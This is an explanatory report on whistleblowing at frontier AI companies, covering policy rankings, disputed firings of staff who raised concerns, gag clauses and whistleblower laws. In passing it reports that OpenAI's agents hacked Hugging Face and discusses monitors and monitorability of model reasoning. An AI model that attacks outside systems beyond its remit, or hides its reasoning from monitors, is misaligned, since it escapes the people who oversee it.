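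The order of the top three means very little. The Institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way reporting, although OpenAI's policy plainly offers it and AIWI had listed this feature as a strength of the 2024 version. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. But OpenAI also got full marks for prompt acknowledgement and feedback, although its published targets cover misconduct, not safety concerns.

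The scores also rest on different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check OpenAI's and Anthropic's against a published policy. Google's come largely from its own survey answers, Meta's from survey answers and a harassment policy, and xAI's from its answers for the previous edition, because it didn't reply this time. The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it. Still, the gap between xAI and the others is large enough to suggest a real difference in what they've disclosed, though not necessarily in how they treat people.

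A panel of seven experts separately graded the companies' governance and accountability, though not every expert graded every area. They considered company structure and past treatment of staff as well as the policies, and each expert decided how much weight to give these factors. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Google DeepMind's grade was lower than OpenAI's even though Google's policy had scored higher.

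AIWI, which doesn't rank companies, compared OpenAI's 2024 policy with the EU directive and with principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International. It had whistleblowing specialists review the analysis, then sent OpenAI its recommendations. In January 2026 AIWI judged that the new policy at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical, and called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. The Institute's higher score for Anthropic doesn't really contradict that, because Anthropic earned full marks on the AI-specific items, while OpenAI's policy covers a wider range of wrongdoing.

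The raters disagree about whether OpenAI has a separate way to report its senior leaders. The Institute gave it full marks on this, while AIWI found no such process in the policy. They agree that OpenAI offers no appeal and no measure of how well its system works. The Institute gave all nine companies zero for tracking outcomes such as retaliation and the satisfaction of people who reported.

AIWI advises staff to see an independent lawyer before raising anything serious internally. It cites research finding that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people may report to their employer first, so that figure doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier.

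### Who published first

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy, a few months after a public row over agreements that seemed to restrict what staff could tell regulators. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* questioned how much of the policy was public relations. The policy was three pages long and had no separate category for AI safety concerns. OpenAI added one, with its own review, in the 13-page version of January 2026.

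When the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) began its campaign for publication in July 2025, no other frontier company had followed OpenAI in publishing its whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had an anonymous line for reports about its scaling policy by mid-2024, but in the Future of Life Institute's November survey, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), it still described its whistleblowing policy as non-public. Anthropic published its narrower procedure soon afterwards, and OpenAI published a longer version of its own on 12 January 2026. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* presented this as a contest between the two companies.

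Rivalry may have played a part, but it's hard to separate from other pressures. AIWI was campaigning with more than 35 signatories, and a California law that requires large AI developers to give staff an anonymous channel had just taken effect. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before it received AIWI's recommendations. By July 2026, almost two years after OpenAI first published its policy, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI still hadn't released a full one.

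## What happened to staff whose objections were overruled?

Google and OpenAI forbid retaliation, and both have dismissed people who had recently objected to something the company did. Neither accepts that it punished anyone for objecting. Retaliation is hard to prove because it depends on a manager's motive, and managers seldom put a bad motive in writing.

Suppose the evaluator from the earlier example asks for her two-week delay on a Monday, and on Friday the company dismisses her for copying test results to her own laptop. She did copy them. Her dismissal could still be retaliation if half her team copy results every week and nobody minds. Five questions help to tell the difference:

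- What did she raise? A warning about the launch matters here, while a row over her bonus doesn't.
- Who knew about it? A manager who had never heard of her objection can't have punished her for it.
- How soon did the company act? Four days looks suspicious, unless security staff happened to find the files that week.
- What reason did the company give? A specific reason, in writing, that stays the same afterwards is easier to check than a vague one.
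- Did the company treat other people alike? If three colleagues copied the same files and got a warning, the files probably weren't the whole reason.

Whether the company treated others who broke the same rule equally is often the most decisive question, but outsiders can hardly ever answer it because the company holds those records. The company may also have decent reasons to say little, such as protecting the privacy of someone who complained. Motives can also be mixed, since the evaluator may have broken a rule that the company does enforce, and her manager may also have been glad of the excuse.

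### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

Gebru and Mitchell led a Google team that studied AI ethics. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they pick up from internet text. That November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree a date to leave if Google wouldn't meet her conditions. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising Google's record on diversity and urging colleagues to stop putting work into improving it.

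At the start of December Google told Gebru that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and cited the email to the group. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the team had submitted the paper a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that the paper ignored relevant research. Other researchers doubted that Google held everyone to that standard. One of them, Nicolas Le Roux, said reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review.

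Le Roux's remark is useful evidence of unequal treatment of the paper, but it is not about the end of Gebru's job. Managers clearly knew about her objection and ended her employment within days, but it's less clear whether the paper or the email mattered more to them. Even by Google's account, she lost her job over something she had written to colleagues, although many employers would object to a manager who told people to stop working on a company programme.

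Mitchell criticised Google publicly after Gebru left. According to Axios, she also used automated scripts to search her own messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's firing. The alleged breach and the dissent were largely the same activity, so it would help to know how Google treats employees who move similar files for reasons unrelated to dissent, which it hasn't disclosed.

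The paper came out at a conference in March 2021, with Gebru credited by name and Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google changed its procedures for sensitive departures and for reviewing research, but it didn't publish the findings of its inquiry into Gebru's exit.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 after an internal investigation into leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Silicon could not establish what either man had supposedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people.

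That June, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its secrets, and had sent it to board members after a security incident. He said he got a formal warning for that. He described the leak as a brainstorming document about safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for comments, and The Free Press Journal reports that he considered it benign. He also said OpenAI told him the memo was the reason he was being fired and not just warned. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns he raised hadn't led to his departure.

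Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he shared the document, but they disagree about whether it was sensitive and whether his memo made the penalty worse. Izmailov's dismissal slightly supports OpenAI's account, because he isn't known to have complained about security, but nobody can properly judge how much weight to give it without knowing what he did.

Office politics could also explain Aschenbrenner's firing. Silicon described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who reportedly helped remove chief executive Sam Altman for a few days in November 2023. Aschenbrenner also appears not to have signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. If managers punished him for either reason, it would be unfair, but it wouldn't be retaliation for raising a safety concern.

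### Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI

Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president for product policy, opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica for adults. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired her in January. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company also said her departure was unrelated to issues she had raised.

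She had objected to the feature, and OpenAI dismissed her while still planning to release it. Outsiders can't establish more than that because neither the colleague's complaint nor the record of OpenAI's investigation is public. A sound complaint would justify dismissing her even if she was right about the feature, and an unsound one wouldn't prove retaliation, because investigators can make mistakes. OpenAI delayed the feature again in March 2026, but that doesn't show that anyone had accepted her argument.

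### Korbak, Balesni and Wang at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been close to most of its main safety disputes that summer. Their letter and the press coverage make this the best-documented of the disputed exits, although the central allegation is still missing from the public record.

Tomek Korbak worked on monitorability, or how well people can detect what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before acting. He was also the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July. Mikita Balesni also worked on monitorability, and on tests of whether models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak and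 colleagues credit her with the term "pacing", a deliberate limit on the speed of AI development, and say that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for it.

All three had argued with the company or criticised it. Korbak said he told colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access, while Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry, so it seems to have overruled him at least partly. Balesni was promoting a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. On X, Balesni put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, and Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so.

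#### The leak inquiry

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI announced an internal leak investigation. The Wall Street Journal later described what followed in a report that Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

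Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and METR had hired him to help with the Hugging Face inquiry. Some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

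Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information. The three also deny being its source, and say the article undermined their own work on an agreement between companies. That is a reasonable argument against a deliberate leak, but it doesn't rule out a careless remark.

#### What OpenAI told each of them

Korbak says he was told only that he had communicated wrongly with METR, without details or anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026). He and his colleagues said OpenAI was making up its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along.

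Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. He had also discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her access for recruiting, failed to remove it when she asked nearly a year earlier, and mixed the two inboxes on her phone. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman then told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to how Wang used the access, but it has given no public explanation.

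The spokeswoman also said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal but hadn't fired anyone solely for using it. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. They protect secrets if a phone is stolen, but they also make it impossible to check later what someone sent, which is awkward for both sides.

#### The letter and the reply

The three published their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies on 8 October. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve monitorability, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside experts. They also mentioned a rumour about a board-level memo that someone had shared, and said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

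OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note that Financial Express printed in full. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and agreed about monitorability. The company later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. These descriptions are compatible, but OpenAI hasn't publicly said what the information was, which rule was broken or who received the information.

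Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger openly sceptical of OpenAI's record, suggested that the Aschenbrenner case might explain the vagueness. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI told him exactly what he had done wrong, which made the company look worse. Mowshowitz also accepted that OpenAI might have legal and ethical reasons for keeping quiet.

#### Was it retaliation?

The researchers had raised safety concerns, and people near the top knew. OpenAI's chief scientist was in the Slack channel where Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal on monitorability, which resembled the one Balesni later helped to write. But the timing suggests that the leak inquiry was the trigger, since the three had been arguing for months and lost their jobs a week after the phone checks. Signing the pacing petition can't be the whole reason either, unless OpenAI had some way of choosing these three from the 394 who signed.

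However, the inquiry was connected to their safety work. Investigators suspected Greenblatt, and Korbak and Balesni were in touch with him because of METR's investigation and the monitorability proposal. Their work would therefore have put them under suspicion even if nobody wanted to punish them for it. Determining whether OpenAI then treated them more harshly than other people would require knowing what happened to the other staff whom investigators questioned, and to any employee who used disappearing messages for something unrelated to safety.

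The public evidence makes retaliation plausible but doesn't prove it, and the remaining staff could be afraid either way. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, but an employee who can't tell which rule the three broke would have good reason to be cautious.

#### After the dismissals

In August, before the firings, Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI not punish any employee for protected whistleblowing, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records in AI agent hacking probe*. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman what the three fired employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November, according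 to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop outside auditors, but it did not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. However, OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Letting the company choose the interviewees does not address Wang's concern that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was going on.

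### The warning before the Hugging Face attack

The House Democrats' letter also describes a much clearer case of an overruled objection. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that they needed quick testing to keep the releases on schedule. The lawmakers took this from the New York Times and said OpenAI had left the warnings out when it answered an earlier letter in August.

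OpenAI has since built new monitors. In October it said that they flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the attack, as Constantin reported. This suggests that better monitoring was possible and would have been worth some delay. However, OpenAI ran the test itself on an attack it already knew about, so the result doesn't show how well the monitors would catch a new one.

### People who resigned

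Someone who resigns over safety may have been overruled on a particular decision, or may have lost faith in the company without making a proposal it could reject. Public letters often don't make clear which happened. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team and left in 2024, made the fairly specific complaint that his team was struggling for computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the same year and gave up equity to stay free to criticise the company, said he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly.

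Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 after two years as a researcher, the same week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she described "deep reservations" about the advertising strategy and its potential for manipulating users, who tell ChatGPT very private things. She suggested funding the service in other ways or putting users' data under independent control. She didn't describe managers rejecting any of these ideas, so the essay shows that she disagreed with OpenAI's decision to run advertisements, but not that OpenAI heard her objection and overruled it.

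Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned the same week. In a public letter, he wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, not only AI, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions. He also wanted to write and study poetry. Readers took the letter as a warning about Anthropic, and it may have been one, but it did not mention an overruled proposal or make clear which decision he wanted to change.

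METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack alarmed Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, according to the Journal. He resigned days later, in September 2026, and warned publicly that some researchers saw a real risk that the AI they were building would kill everyone. As the Journal reported it, his warning was about the whole industry, not about a request that Anthropic had refused. After he left, Amodei and Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the idea of pacing. Coxon wasn't solely responsible, since Wang and other staff had already called for a slowdown over the summer, but his resignation seems to have helped make the idea hard to ignore.

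The table lists each concern, what happened to the person who raised it, and what happened to the idea. If a change came after someone left, that person did not necessarily cause it.

| Person | Concern | Company's decision | Personal outcome | Later fate of the concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Risks of large language models; Google's order to withdraw a paper on them | Refused her conditions | Google says she resigned; she says it fired her | Paper published; Google changed its research review |
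| Margaret Mitchell, Google | Google's treatment of Gebru; race and gender inequity | Gebru's exit stood | Fired; Google alleged she moved confidential files | Google changed its procedures for sensitive departures |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Weak security against foreign theft | Warned him for taking his memo to the board, by his account | Fired over an alleged leak, which he disputes | No change clearly traceable to his memo |
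| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI | Erotica in ChatGPT | Kept the plan | Fired for alleged discrimination, which she denies | Feature delayed again |
| Tomek Korbak, OpenAI | Too little access for METR; loss of monitorability | Allowed METR a limited inquiry | Fired; disputes the stated breach | OpenAI named METR as an assessor, on terms that critics find too narrow |
| Mikita Balesni, OpenAI | Designs that hide a model's reasoning | No public refusal | Fired; disputes the stated breach | OpenAI endorsed an industry-wide commitment |
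| Jasmine Wang, OpenAI | AI development moving too fast | No public refusal | Fired; disputes the stated breach | Altman endorsed pacing before her dismissal |
| Two OpenAI employees | Poor monitoring of new models in tests | Executives put the schedule first | Unclear | OpenAI built new monitors after the attack |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Advertisements that could manipulate users | Began testing advertisements | Resigned | Her alternatives were not part of the launch |
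| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Difficulty of acting on stated values | No specific proposal named | Resigned | Too general to trace |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | Risk that AI kills everyone | No refused request reported | Resigned | Amodei and Altman endorsed pacing |

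## What may current and former staff say in public?

People who leave an AI company are usually still bound by contracts they signed with it, and many own shares that they can't freely sell. Either constraint can keep them from explaining in public why they left.

A confidentiality duty covers information, whether flattering or embarrassing, and usually continues after the job ends. A non-disparagement clause covers criticism, including opinions and criticism based on public facts. Under a confidentiality duty alone, the evaluator from the earlier example could tell a reporter that her company is careless, provided she didn't reveal that it had tested an older version of the model. A non-disparagement clause would prohibit her from calling the company careless even if she revealed nothing confidential.

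Confidentiality is easier to defend, because AI companies have real secrets, some of which could help a criminal. But it also prevents the evaluator from sharing the detail about the older version, and without that evidence her warning is vague and easy for the company to deny.

Equity gives staff a financial reason to stay quiet. Employees typically earn their shares, or "vest" them, over several years. Suppose the evaluator has $400,000 of vested equity and another $600,000 still to vest. If she resigns or is fired, she loses the $600,000. This arrangement is common and gives current staff good reason to be cautious. She would normally keep the $400,000 whatever she said afterwards. However, shares in a private company are hard to sell without its permission, so an employer that decides who may sell has some power over her, and one that can cancel vested equity has much more.

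### OpenAI's exit agreement

Until May 2024, when the journalist Kelsey Piper described it in Vox, OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing staff from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, could lose their vested equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused. His vested equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). He said it made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He had no assurance that he would keep any of it.

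Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel equity. His signature doesn't prove he had read the relevant passages. But it isn't very reassuring that OpenAI never used the power, because the threat alone could make people sign.

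Within a week of Piper's first article, OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, unless the company had made the same promise in return. It also told them it wouldn't cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity and remained free to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger whistleblower laws, credit media coverage for the reversal and say the law gave him little protection.

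Confidentiality duties to OpenAI still applied. That July, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could also penalise staff for talking to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected such disclosures.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

In July 2024 the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded to a claim on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic had used similar agreements. He wrote that the company had never tied non-disparagement to vested equity, but had routinely included it in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the US. He said Anthropic had been removing these terms since 1 June because they conflicted with its mission. People who had already signed could disclose that they had, and Anthropic wouldn't enforce the old clauses against anyone raising safety concerns. This promise was narrower than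 a full release, since it didn't obviously cover other complaints, for example about pay.

Google DeepMind's British contracts attracted little attention for another two years. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries, and that in principle she could never criticise the company. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just left over military work, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024. He said that it had no exemption for protected disclosures, which are reports that employers cannot legally punish. He had objected to the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September, without result, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

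Kokotajlo was able to refuse when he left, but some Google DeepMind staff had already agreed to a lifetime ban and discovered it only when Liguori's interview prompted them to check. Dozens discussed it on an internal messaging platform, and some posted a "1984" emoji.

In response, a Google executive told staff on 30 October that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said Google had "recently" removed the post-employment part of the clause from its terms for new hires, so they still can't disparage Google while they work there. Existing contracts still contain the lifetime ban, and Google hasn't said whether it will amend them.

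NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that staff told The Washington Post they wanted the clause removed from existing contracts too. They have a point, because although a former employee who relied on the executive's message might have a good defence in court, few people would want to be the test case, and a later executive could take a different view. One employee suspected that an unenforceable clause could only be there to intimidate people. It might instead be old text that nobody had reviewed, but it would probably frighten staff either way. Google pointed to its internal channels and its ban on retaliation, according to *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026).

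A company that had learned from a rival would have fixed its contracts before its own staff complained. Anthropic comes closest to this. It says it began fixing them about a week after OpenAI's reversal and a month before the public claim on LessWrong, though it told the public only after that claim. It may have acted to avoid the same scandal, but that would still be learning from a rival.

Google looks much more like a company that gave in to publicity about its own contracts. It had more than two years to check them after the OpenAI row, and by Kirsch's account it didn't act on his private complaint either. The word "recently" leaves open whether Google changed the terms for new hires before Liguori spoke, but its promise not to enforce the old clause came nine days after her interview.

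### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws were too narrow because many of the risks came from conduct that wasn't yet illegal. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous.

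The letter asked AI companies to accept four principles. The table sets them against what three developers have publicly done.

| Demand | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't ban criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding vested benefits | Mostly met in 2024; mutual clauses stayed | Mostly met in 2024 | Partly met; old contracts unchanged |
| Provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Partly met; anonymous line, but Compliance decides what reaches the board | Partly met; anonymous channel for breaches of its scaling policy | Unclear; internal channels exist |
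| Support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets | Disputed since the October 2026 dismissals | No known ban; hard to verify | Not met while old contracts forbid criticism |
| Don't retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | No public promise known | No public promise known | No public promise known |

Meta and xAI don't appear to have made public commitments on criticism similar to those of OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta's planned procedure for reporting AI risks would only partly meet the demand for an anonymous route, because reports would stay inside the company.

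Companies have found bans on criticism the easiest restriction to give up, because the bans were embarrassing and protected no trade secrets. Letting staff publish confidential information is a much larger concession. A company can reasonably worry that an employee who loses an argument will decide that the other routes have failed and publish details that help a competitor or an attacker. The signatories partly accepted this concern, agreeing that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed, and should avoid releasing secrets unnecessarily. But if the company alone judges whether its process is adequate, an employee who has used it and lost still depends on the company's judgment.

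### A danger that breaks no law

Whistleblower laws can override a contract, but the reports they cover depend on where the employee works. Suppose the evaluator repeats her tests and finds that the new model can break into a hospital's network and shut it down without human help. She estimates that such an attack could kill about 20 patients. The company has followed its own safety framework, and its lawyers have found no legal breach. When the company launches the model, she wants to warn someone.

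#### California

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the largest models from retaliating against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. Employees may report the danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Developers can't use contracts to prevent these reports.

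The evaluator qualifies as a person because her job is to assess serious safety risks. A colleague in marketing who saw the same results wouldn't qualify, and nor would a contractor. (California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly for reports of lawbreaking.)

The danger in her case doesn't qualify, however, because SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. If she had good reason to think the model could shut down ten hospitals at once, she would probably be protected. The incident must also be one of three kinds: expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control. A model that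 only advised a human hacker might not count, however many people died.

SB 53 also protects reports that the developer has broken SB 53 itself. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so she could be protected for reporting a breach of the framework even if 50 casualties were not at stake. But in this example the company followed its framework.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. This improves on a purely voluntary channel, but it covers only the same narrow set of dangers and breaches. With quarterly reporting, a concern about a launch could also easily reach officers and directors after the launch.

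#### The United Kingdom

British law would suit the evaluator better. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can make a protected disclosure if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show one of several failures, including that somebody's health or safety is likely to be endangered. The danger needn't involve a breach of law or a minimum number of deaths.

The word "likely" could still be an obstacle. In a 2003 case about a neighbouring part of the section, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read it as "probable or more probable than not". A researcher who puts the chance of a disaster at 5% might struggle to meet that test. She could reply that the Act's test is whether people are likely to be endangered, not whether they are likely to die.

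Section 43J of the Act voids any agreement to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. Google DeepMind's lifetime ban would therefore be unenforceable against an employee who used a proper route to report that a model could endanger hospital patients. But the clause otherwise remains in force. Someone who merely says that Google shouldn't work with armies is giving an opinion, and may not be disclosing the kind of information that the Act protects. Section 43J therefore doesn't resolve the complaint from Liguori and Kirsch, and removing the clause would still matter.

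#### The European Union

The EU's whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of particular EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. People can't sign away their rights under the directive, and they remain protected if their report is wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds for it.

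Read strictly, the directive doesn't cover a danger that breaks no law, but the evaluator might still have a case. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so launching a model that can shut down hospitals may be a breach even if the company's lawyers disagree. The directive also treats conduct that defeats a rule's purpose as a breach. But she would have to connect her warning to the AI Act, which is a hard legal judgement for someone whose expertise is in testing models.

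### What a federal law would add

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law protects private-sector staff only when they report specific kinds of wrongdoing, and AI safety warnings usually don't qualify. They find most state laws similarly narrow, with New York an exception. A federal trade-secrets law lets people give secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law.

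The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan US Senate bill from the Republican Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, would fill much of this gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. A danger likely to kill twenty people could plausibly qualify. The bill would also cover reports of security lapses that might let someone steal an advanced model, the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo at OpenAI.

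An employee could report to a regulator, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress, a supervisor, or someone else at the company with power to act. Journalists and outside safety researchers aren't on the list. A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could seek a jury trial in federal court if there was no final decision after 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice the back pay she was owed, and compensation. No contract could waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

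The table shows whether each law would probably protect the evaluator, given her estimate of 20 deaths.

| Law | If she tells her employer | If she tells the government | If she tells a journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No; the danger is too small | No; the danger is too small | No |
| New York's labour law | Yes | Yes, normally after telling her employer | No |
| UK Employment Rights Act | Yes | Yes, if she goes to the right body | Only under stricter conditions |
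| EU directive | If she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | On the same condition | Usually only after official reports fail, or if the danger is imminent |
| US federal law at present | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Yes | Yes | No |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His office blames restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements for discouraging reports to the government in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which lists 22 groups that wrote in support of the bill, including the National Whistleblower Center. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*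 (2026). The House version went to a committee in May 2025, but by late November 2026 the committee still hadn't held a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues considered this the best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers were still arguing over additions to the bill at the start of December. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January have to start again.

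Federal law could also weaken existing state protections. One sponsor's office told Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable AI systems, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. The restrictions on states, as Broadband Breakfast describes them, cover risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so SB 53's protection for individual employees might survive. In November that sponsor, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would keep state laws more protective than the federal one, but her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to it.

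## When has staff pressure changed a company's decision?

When staff pressure has changed an AI company's decision, it was usually because the company needed those employees or wanted to avoid looking bad. Whistleblower laws may protect an employee who reports a danger, but they don't require her employer to take her advice.

### Where staff get their leverage

AI companies depend on the few people who know how to build the strongest models. Competition for them in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. Not all staff have this leverage. A company that would do a lot to keep a star researcher might readily let the evaluator from the earlier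 example go, even if she is the one who saw the test results.

Staff also have more leverage when many of them threaten to leave together, because a company can survive one resignation but probably not the loss of most of its staff in a week. A joint threat works only if each person believes that the others will leave and that there will be jobs for all of them elsewhere.

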